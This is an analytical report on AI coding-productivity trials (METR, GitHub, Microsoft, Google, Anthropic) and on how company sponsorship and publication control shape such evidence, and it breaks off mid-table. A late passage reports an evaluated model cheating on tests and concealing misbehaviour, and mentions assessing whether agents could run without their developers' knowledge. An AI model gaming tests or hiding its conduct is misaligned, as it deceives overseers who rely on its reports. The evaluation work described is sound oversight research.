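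Some readers trusted METR selectively. The newsletter Top Carbon Chauvinist accepted the slowdown but warned of a catch in an earlier METR study that was more favourable to AI tools. METR produced both studies, so its funding is not a reason to trust one more than the other. The programming trial's use of real work and human participants could still be a good reason to prefer it.

Economists affected the trial's reception mainly through their forecasts. They expected AI to cut completion times by 39%, even though METR had told them about the trial's design and offered them money for accuracy. The size of their error made the result newsworthy, but it was also a reason for caution, because a surprising finding with a confidence interval that nearly reaches zero needs more confirmation than one that fits what researchers already know.

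Many readers took the main lesson to be that people cannot judge their own productivity. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* drew this conclusion, and so did Steve Newman, who called the trial rigorous in his newsletter, Second Thoughts. Newman has ties to METR, which lists him as a donor, and Becker and colleagues thank him for reviewing the paper closely.

The most useful endorsement came from a participant, Domenic Denicola, who maintains a project that imitates a web browser in JavaScript and completed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends. One task with AI took him more than four hours instead of the half hour he had expected, and he wondered whether METR had just been unlucky. He decided to trust the statistics because he had also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI, in both directions. He could see from his notes how much time he had lost to the AI's mistakes.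 He had enjoyed some repetitive tasks more with AI, which may be why they had felt faster.

### A result METR did not expect

Much of the trust in METR's finding of a slowdown comes from the belief that METR did not want to find one, and its staff did have little reason to play down AI's abilities. In a post about its communications, METR (2025) explained that many of its researchers think AI is advancing quickly and worry that society is unprepared for it. METR had also recently published evidence that AI agents could complete increasingly long tasks, a trend that was hard to reconcile with the slowdown.

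METR's account of how it chose a headline supports this argument. The staff thought the participants' overestimates were better established than the slowdown and more likely to hold elsewhere. They considered a main chart that showed only that developers overestimate their speed-up. They kept the words "AI slows down" because they had measured a slowdown, and because leaving it out would mislead readers if METR's own view of AI turned out to be wrong. They said they were free to do this because METR is an independent nonprofit.

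METR still had something to gain. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) presents the trial as part of an effort to detect when AI begins to speed up AI research. If programmers cannot tell whether AI helps them, companies cannot rely on staff surveys to detect that speed-up and need experiments like METR's. A surprising result also brings attention to a small organisation. METR therefore had reasons to want a gap between belief and reality, but it could have found one without finding a slowdown, for example if people believed they had saved 20% of their time and had really saved 5%.

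METR's motives therefore make it less likely that it tilted its analysis towards a slowdown. But its sample was only 16 people, and its motives are no evidence that the result applies to other programmers.

### Too few people, new tools and old code

Sixteen people is a small sample, even with about 15 tasks each. Willison (2025), a programmer, noted on his blog that a quarter of the participants worked faster with AI and three quarters worked slower. If AI made no difference and each person was equally likely to be faster or slower, at least 12 of 16 would be slower about 4% of the time. This crude check suggests that the result did not come entirely from a few unlucky individuals. The bigger problem is that 16 volunteers, some of them from METR's professional networks, cannot represent all experienced programmers.

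Critics argued most about the participants' experience with the tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and Willison suspected that learning it had slowed them down. The one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, published in the trade newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, also stressed inexperience, though it wrongly described METR as giving AI to some developers and not to others.

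Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead authors, replied to Willison that 90% or more of the participants already had reasonable experience of prompting language models. Some earlier studies had found a speed-up among people with no more experience of their tools than METR's participants had, so inexperience alone could not explain why METR's result was different. Rush also pointed out that heavy users of AI might become worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful by comparison. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial could not measure their effect.

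The data partly support METR against the objection that participants slowed down because they lacked practice with Cursor. Participants who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Denicola had little experience with AI agents because Google, his employer, barred him from using outside tools at work, but he doubted that this mattered much because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. One fast programmer with more than 50 hours of practice is too little evidence that more practice would have prevented the slowdown, though it remains possible.

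METR largely agreed with critics who called the projects unusual. The participants knew their code intimately, so AI had less to offer them, and the projects had strict standards for style, testing and documentation. Denicola found that the agent ignored conventions followed in neighbouring files and could not reliably turn web standards into code. He thought its stylistic lapses would hardly matter on a throwaway project. Becker and colleagues wrote that their data were consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, and participants did slow down less on tasks they knew less well.

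Participants knew when they were using AI and timed themselves. They expected AI to help, so any bias in their reports would probably have hidden a slowdown. They were also paid by the hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. Hourly pay applied to every task, so it could explain the slowdown only if AI made it easier to waste time. AI may have done so a little, since participants were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time on tasks with AI.

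### Why METR distrusted its follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task for long periods with little supervision. Ten of the original participants returned, and 47 new programmers joined from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR published the results in February 2026.

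| Participants | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new participants | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates show programmers working faster with AI, but both intervals include no effect. The evidence for a change since the original trial is stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 0.82 for the returning programmers, compared with 1.19 for the original 16, a fall of about 31%. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent gives an interval of 5% to 50% for that fall. Some of the fall could be due to which programmers chose to return.

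METR did not present these figures as a reliable measure of AI's effect. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI less worthwhile.

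This selection effect can hide a benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5, a saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 6 hours without AI and 5.5 with it. The measured saving falls to about 8%, although the AI is just as useful.

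METR therefore thought its estimates probably understated the true speed-up. This holds only if programmers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, and the 2025 trial had shown that they can badly misjudge its benefits. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, offers some support. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so their expectations were evidently somewhat informative, even if they were too high.

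The trial had other problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, could not easily say how long a task had taken. Some programmers' work also differed in quality with and without AI.

METR disowned the follow-up data even though the new figures fitted its expectations much better than the old ones, which is further evidence of good faith. But its caveats about both trials implied that AI could be more useful than the headline numbers indicated, as its staff also tended to believe. Its evidence of selection is strong enough to justify the caveat about the follow-up, but does not show how much larger the real speed-up was.

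Any trial that forbids AI will face this problem once people depend on it. Active Site largely avoided it in 2025 because its participants were new to laboratory work and had no established way of doing it with AI. METR has proposed shorter and better-paid trials. It could also require some people to work without AI throughout, but then the keenest AI users would be even less likely to join. Or it could give everyone fixed tasks, so that nobody could withhold the ones that suited AI, but these would be less realistic than people's own work.

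### The survey of 2026

In May 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much AI helped them, although its own trial had shown such self-reports to be unreliable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Because AI can speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing, METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question.

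METR warned that these answers might be too high, noting that participants in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people it emailed had replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

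Respondents estimated that in March 2025 their work was worth 1.3 times as much with AI as without it. METR was running its original trial at that time and measuring a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But the survey cannot show that the slowdown has ended, because the trial's participants also believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down.

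### What became of the 19%

The follow-up gave people a reason to stop using the 2025 figure to describe current tools, though it did not show that the figure was wrong. Some who had cited the figure stopped using it that way. Dubach's post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* was based partly on METR's slowdown. An October 2026 update to the post describes the slowdown as valid for its original setting but not as a current verdict on experienced developers, though the title, with its claim that productivity hasn't moved, is unchanged.

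Other people made the opposite mistake and announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR considered the data too compromised to support that claim. He added that even a sound trial of individual programmers would reveal little about teams, where faster coding can lead to less stable software.

Not everyone knows about the correction. In one online argument about the survey, a commenter insisted that all the evidence still pointed to a slowdown of about 20%, while another conceded that the 2025 result might be out of date. Articles from July 2025 predate the follow-up, so readers who find them through a search may never learn of it.

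METR's donations page now summarizes the 2025 trial as showing that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI helps them, and does not mention that they were slower with it. In 2025, METR rejected that framing for its main chart because it did not do justice to the slowdown. The framing is a better summary now that the tools have changed, since the gap between what programmers believed and what the trial measured was always the stronger finding.

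## Coding trials run by the companies that sell the tools

METR's slowdown surprised people partly because earlier trials, several of them run by companies with their own coding tools, had found large gains. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reported in 2023 that programmers finished a task about 56% faster with its Copilot assistant. In experiments at Microsoft and two other companies, programmers with AI tools completed about 26% more work, and Google found that its own engineers took about 21% less time.

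These trials took place between 2022 and 2024, mostly with tools that suggest code as a programmer types. They are too old to describe current AI agents, but they show how much a result can change with the task, the participants and the measure of success.

### GitHub's toy web server

GitHub's trial ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a toy web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Peng worked at Microsoft Research, two other authors at GitHub, and the fourth, the economist Mert Demirer, at MIT.

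Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without Copilot, and both groups could search the web. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. GitHub's own teaching platform recorded the times and ran 12 automatic tests on each program, so nobody had to grade the work by hand.

People with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages cover only people who finished, 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without. Leaving out the others could bias the comparison, but if slower people were more likely to give up, it probably made Copilot look less useful than it was. The four slowest finishers were all in the control group, but the result held without them.

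Participants with Copilot guessed, on average, that it had made them 35% more productive. Unlike METR's participants, they underestimated the tool's benefit. The control group's average guess was also 35%, after seeing only a one-minute video of Copilot. Both groups may have been reporting what they expected of such a tool.

Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested a single standard task and had not examined code quality. They also speculated that a 55.8% productivity gain among American computer and mathematical workers, who earn about 2% of the country's GDP, would noticeably affect economic growth. That claim goes well beyond their data, because seventy finished toy servers are very little evidence about the national economy.

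### Three companies' own experiments

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on the use of Copilot in ordinary work at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Two of the six authors, including Peng, worked at Microsoft. The others worked at MIT, Princeton and the Wharton School, and an MIT initiative on generative AI funded the two from MIT.

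The academics joined after the companies had made the main design decisions. Demirer stressed to Dylan Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that the companies designed and ran the experiments, and that he and his colleagues analysed the data. Microsoft was therefore testing its own product on its own staff, and the other two companies were deciding how widely to adopt it.

The main outcome was the number of pull requests (finished changes submitted for colleagues to review) each programmer completed per week. Across 4,867 programmers, using Copilot raised this number by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% interval, about 6% to 46%, is wide for such a large study because weekly output varied greatly and many programmers with access to Copilot did not use it.

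At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the people with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access in April, so the two groups' use of Copilot differed substantially for only a short time.

Cui and colleagues allowed for low take-up by estimating the effect on people who used Copilot because they had access. Suppose access raises a group's average output by 10%, but only 40% of the group use the tool. If access does nothing for the rest, the average gain among users must be 25%. This reasoning fails if the offer itself changes how people work. Accenture also trained the group with access and asked managers to encourage adoption, so any extra effort this inspired would count as Copilot's effect.

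Peng (2024) registered the study reported in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* in October 2024, about ten months after the last experiment ended, and listed six primary outcomes. The registration therefore does little to prevent choosing a convenient outcome afterwards. Pull requests make sense as the main outcome, but the headline would have been different with commits (saved batches of changes), which rose by 13.55%, with an interval that includes zero.

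The companies originally held all the data, and the registration listed none of it as public. The journal record for *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* now lists data files, which should make the analysis easier to check. The academics never saw the code that participants wrote, but Microsoft gave them some indirect measures of quality, such as whether reviewers approved a change.

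GitHub's publicity used more flattering measures. GitHub's *Research* (2024), about Accenture's use of Copilot, highlighted that 96% of people who installed Copilot began accepting suggestions the same day and that 51% found it extremely useful. These figures show that people liked Copilot, but not that they got more done.

### Google's 21%

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024. Their task, adding a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, was more realistic than GitHub's. Half the engineers used three of Google's internal AI features, and the other half switched them off. All nine authors worked for Google, which also held the data.

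The AI group took 96 minutes on average and the control group took 114, a saving of about 16%. A test on the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very slow participants, gave a p-value of 0.038. After adjusting for participants' seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated a saving of 21%, with an interval from a 40% saving to a 3% slowdown and a p-value of 0.086.

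The paper's summary says that AI "significantly shortened" the time, then gives 21% as the best estimate of the effect. The effect was statistically significant in the unadjusted analysis, but the 21% comes from the adjusted analysis, where it was not. The summary mentions the wide interval, but a reader could easily conclude that Google had found a statistically significant 21% saving.

Paradis and colleagues admit that they could not fully remove the risk of bias from evaluating their own team's tools. They say that people outside Google could not use the tools and intellectual property rules made it hard to hire an outside firm to run the trial. A separate team did recruit the engineers. Google had less to gain from publicity than GitHub because it did not sell the tools, but the researchers still cited the result as a reason to keep investing in these features.

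### How much of the gap comes from sponsorship?

The headline percentages are hard to compare because some are time saved and others are extra output. Someone who completes 26% more work in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each piece, so the three-company result is almost the same size as Google's. The table converts each result into the time needed with AI for work that would take an hour without it. For the three-company study, the conversion assumes that people worked the same hours and that pull requests stayed the same size.

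| Trial | Participants and work | Minutes with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Freelancers writing a toy server | 27 (7 to 47) |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | Employees doing ordinary work | 48 (41 to 57) |
| Google | Employees editing unfamiliar code | 47 (36 to 62) |
| METR | Experts working on their own projects | 71 (61 to 83) |

GitHub's figure of 27 minutes is 44 minutes lower than METR's. Google's trial helps explain the gap because it had the same conflict of interest as GitHub's, with employees testing their own company's tools, but different participants, a different task and different tools. Its figure was 47 minutes, so the difference between the two company trials accounts for 20 of the 44 minutes.

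The other 24 minutes of the difference are between Google's trial and METR's. This is the only step where the sponsor changes from a company with its own tools to a nonprofit, but the work changes too. Google's engineers were new to the code and could stop when it passed the tests, while METR's participants knew their code well and had to meet stricter standards. Experience probably matters as well. Walsh reports that in the three-company study, newer and more junior employees gained 27% to 39%, while senior ones gained 8% to 13%.

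Sponsorship could explain some of those 24 minutes, but it is impossible to tell from these trials how much. The difference in tools does not obviously explain them, since METR's were newer and should have helped more. The intervals are also wide, so the split between 20 and 24 minutes is approximate.

Sponsorship could have affected the first 20 minutes too, since a short program written from scratch was a good showcase for Copilot. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that the consultancy McKinsey, which does not make Copilot, found savings of a similar size in a laboratory study of more than 40 of its own programmers. Short, artificial tasks therefore seem to favour AI even when its maker does not choose them. The review also notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub's.

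### An unwelcome result from Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic published Shen and Tamkin's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a randomised study that gave little support to the case for AI coding tools. Professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, so if the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it.

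Screen recordings suggested that people who delegated the work to AI learned less than those who stayed engaged in the work. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the same review describes a similar pattern in trials with 1,222 participants in total, where AI help harmed people's later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

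*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI raised students' test scores and that a smaller gain remained a week later.

Shen and Tamkin's study shows that Anthropic will sometimes publish evidence that AI fails to save time and leaves users knowing less. But there is no public list of the company's studies, so readers cannot tell whether this one is typical.

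The study also doesn't show whether Anthropic's other methods are sound. Random assignment and a quiz with correct answers make a result fairly hard to distort, but a survey of the company's own staff has neither.

### Companies measuring their own researchers

By 2026, AI companies were also measuring how much their models contributed to the companies' own research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, using ratings from Anthropic's own models. OpenAI says it has an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

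These measurements have no control group working without AI, so they are not uplift trials. A model could lead a large share of a company's projects without making research much faster, for example if checking its work takes up most of the time it saves.

Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because they lack the companies' private code, the companies' records of who did what and, in some cases, the models. Anthropic also used a Claude model as the rater, and the model may overlook the same mistakes when rating work as when doing it. Anthropic could test for this by having outside researchers rate a random sample of projects without seeing Claude's ratings.

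Anthropic's incentives are mixed here too, because a high figure impresses investors but can lead to stricter safeguards when it appears in a risk assessment.

### METR checks Anthropic's reasoning

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's argument, made in February, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. A low uplift figure would support that argument. As in biology, most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

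The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if every employee had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

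Five of the 16 employees at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any changes were likely to make the model look safer.

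Anthropic also told employees in the questionnaire that their answers would help it decide whether the model had reached ASL-4. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suggested more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, citing its own trial with programmers.

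METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation of AI research, when AI could greatly speed up research without it. If models ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the general direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This evidence did not exist or was incomplete when Anthropic released the model. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without this evidence.

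METR's review checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its data. METR saw the survey questions and other private material but did not rerun the survey. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed METR to publish without redactions. METR shared its criticisms beforehand and published a second version that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

The trust that helps govern Anthropic also had the authority to request an outside review of the company's next risk report, in August 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on his blog thezvi, that it had not done so.

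### University researchers and Microsoft's data

Academic researchers have produced better evidence on newer tools. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers who used GitHub between 2022 and 2026. All three worked at universities, and Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator provided part of their funding. But Microsoft supplied confidential data on who used Copilot and when. Demirer had also co-written both earlier papers on Copilot, and Musolff had co-written the second.

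Demirer and colleagues matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, then compared how their output changed, so the study was not a randomised trial. They used the previous year because many programmers who seem to work without AI today may use it privately.

People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To reduce this problem, the researchers required both programmers in a pair to be active on the adoption date. They also applied the method to two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects. These checks make the results more credible, but people who adopt AI agents may still have more ambitious plans than people who adopt other tools.

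The table shows programmers' estimated output after they adopted all the kinds of tool studied, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

This one study, with the same funders and data supplier throughout, found a seventeenfold increase in code, a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases, the versions that programmers package for other people to use. A company could advertise either of the first two figures, while a sceptic could cite the third, so the choice of outcome can matter far more than the choice of sponsor.

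Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because AI can write code quickly but someone still has to review it, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. They also found more new apps in online stores but no increase in the total use of new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because only the first figure includes autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases did.

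The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes. If one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises by only 11%. Less active programmers had larger percentage gains, so total commits probably rose by less than 180%. The figures also cover only public code, which leaves out most company software.

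The university-funded study found a larger benefit from Copilot than the company-run experiments did. For the original autocomplete version, Demirer and colleagues found a 36% increase in commits, compared with 13.55% in the three companies' experiments. The difference probably comes from the methods and participants, and the company figure has a wide interval.

Microsoft's role still limits what others can check. Demirer and colleagues left out charts of when people adopted two of the Copilot tools because the data were sensitive. Some other tools leave public traces on GitHub, such as the instruction files programmers write for Anthropic's Claude Code and the labels OpenAI's Codex attaches to its work. Another team could use these traces to repeat much of the analysis for those tools without either company's permission, but it would need Microsoft's data to do the same for Copilot's autocomplete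 and interactive agent.

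## Who decides whether results are published

Demirer and colleagues left out some charts because Microsoft's data were sensitive. A company has even more control over research by its own staff, because it can decide never to publish it. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left as a result.

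### The dispute at OpenAI

One of them was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. He told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises WIRED's article. Other insiders said the company preferred to publicise good news, such as a finding that its tools save users 40 to 60 minutes a day, over research on job losses. Landymore's *Closed Book* notes that WIRED had four sources for the departures.

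OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal message that he did not want staff to avoid hard subjects. He added that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". This could mean OpenAI should fix the problems it finds, but it could also justify withholding a finding until the company has a remedy to announce. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, but a larger team can still publish selectively.

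Some of this is well documented. METR's staff page *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he worked on OpenAI's economic research team and has since joined METR. WIRED saw Kwon's message, and OpenAI made its denial publicly. But the claim that OpenAI avoids publishing bad news comes from unnamed people and from a farewell message they described. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* names a study that OpenAI blocked. The accusation concerns economic research in general, not an uplift trial.

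Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained under his own name when he left in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and its publications faced review from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers under Chatterji. Brundage's complaint supports the claim that publishing at OpenAI was difficult, but not that favorable findings were easier to publish.

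Gizmodo, citing WIRED, also reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control in politics. The published research could become one-sided even if nobody suppresses a study, because economists who know they work under Lehane may not propose a study of layoffs.

OpenAI would not need to publish anything false either. If a chatbot saves workers an hour a day, they may get more done, or their employer may need fewer of them. A company can measure the time saved accurately and never study the effect on jobs. Anthropic has not avoided the subject. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and the company published the unwelcome result about programmers' learning. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation, so bad news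 can also look self-interested.

According to the vendor Enterprise DNA, OpenAI introduced an Economic Research Exchange in 2026, meant to support independent research with access to data on how people use OpenAI's products. This would resolve Cunningham's complaint only if the researchers can publish without OpenAI's consent.

### Meta's missing results

Meta has left out results in a different way. Its April 2025 model card, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, describes "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help malicious people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, but doesn't report the results. The same part of the card does include a conclusion about cyberattacks, that Llama 4 does not plausibly enable a catastrophe.

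Meta asked the question that an uplift trial answers, but the card does not mention any participants, so the tests may have involved only the model. This evidence does not justify accusing Meta of hiding an uplift trial. Meta did know how to run one, because it had done so for the earlier Llama 3. Ho and Berg mention that trial as an example of a text-based test.

The cyber results Meta reported were reassuring. It may have left out the biology results because they were worse, because it thought them sensitive, or because it wrote the card carelessly. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted about one page on the most serious risks in a card of more than 14 pages, which fits carelessness at least as well as concealment.

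The omission is more serious because people can download Llama 4 and run it themselves, and Meta cannot add a filter to those copies if a later test finds a risk. But the licence lets outsiders modify the model, so researchers who comply with Meta's acceptable-use policy could run the missing trial without asking Meta for a special version.

Meta has since started to publish much more. It updated its framework for the most severe risks and promised a new kind of safety report. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a model released in April 2026, runs to more than 150 pages. A long report can still omit an inconvenient test, but it gives outsiders far more to check.

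In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta at least disclosed testing whether Llama 4 could help with chemical and biological weapons. The table lists no such tests for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, which may have done none or kept them private. Because Meta mentioned its test, critics can ask for the results. Companies that mention nothing avoid being asked, which gives them a reason not to disclose their tests.

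### How sound trials can add up to a false picture

Leaving some trials unpublished can mislead readers even if the published ones contain no mistakes. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate at some task by 10 percentage points, from 30% to 40%, and researchers run 40 trials with 45 people in each group. The standard error of each trial's result is √(0.3 × 0.7/45 + 0.4 × 0.6/45), or 10 points, so about a third of the trials will, by chance, find a difference below 0 or above 20 points.

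The table shows what a reader could expect to find by pooling the published trials.

| Published trials | Average difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| The 20 with the lowest results | 2 | −2 to 6 |
| The 20 with the highest results | 18 | 14 to 22 |

Someone who saw only the lowest 20 results would conclude that AI probably made little difference, while seeing only the highest 20 would suggest a very large one. Neither interval contains the true value. If companies kept selecting trials in the same way, more trials would just narrow the interval around the wrong number.

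No company is known to have run 40 such trials, but a few are enough to create a bias. If a company runs two and publishes only the lower result, that result will average about 4 points when the true effect is 10. Developers would be tempted to publish the lower result of a misuse trial and the higher result of a coding trial. A donor worried about biological risk could gain from publishing the higher result of a misuse trial.

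Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many trials took place. Gupta and colleagues compiled a table of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift studies from 2023 to 2026. It includes a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, in which the researchers found no significant uplift from Claude 3, so some null results are disclosed. But a table compiled afterwards cannot include trials that nobody disclosed.

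### Outside researchers who need permission

METR, Cunningham's new employer, also works under restrictions from OpenAI. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication (METR, 2026). METR had accepted a similar review of its GPT-5 report in 2025, and it disclosed the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These evaluations had no human participants and were not uplift trials, but outside researchers who want an unreleased model for an uplift trial could face similar terms.

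METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information but would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR also says it changed no conclusion and did not soften its tone. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

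OpenAI allowed the GPT-5.6 Sol report to include enough criticism to make this believable. METR found that the model cheated on tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. METR also reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour.

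But METR's main conclusion suited OpenAI. METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The report therefore does not show what OpenAI would have done if METR had found the model too dangerous to release. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on private information. METR based some of its reassurance on private information, including incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to it. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

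METR's confidentiality rules also limit what its staff can say outside official reports. Staff may comment on a company only if public information supports the comment. They should not say, for example, that no company has a model that can nearly do some task, because METR may have seen an unreleased model that can. Staff refer to private models by code names such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers. These rules are sensible ways to prevent leaks, but they also mean that few people inside METR can check a colleague's reading of the evidence, and that the public cannot take an employee's silence as reassurance.

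METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without the companies' knowledge. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, each company had its own private report, and a public report of more than 300 pages covered all four. The companies decided what private information of theirs METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

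The companies kept considerable power in other ways. Each could leave without public notice any time before it approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and left. This creates the same problem as an unpublished trial, because companies with the most troubling results have the most reason to leave. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

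METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. An editor might cut such claims for ordinary reasons, but the lack of comparisons is a loss for readers, who would want to know which company was the most careless. One reader commented below METR's summary that evaluators need the relationship more than companies need the evaluation.

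Researchers who use only public models avoid most of these restrictions. The table compares four of METR's projects, including its trial with programmers and its review of Anthropic's risk report.

| Project | Private information from companies | Companies' power over publication |
|---|---|---|
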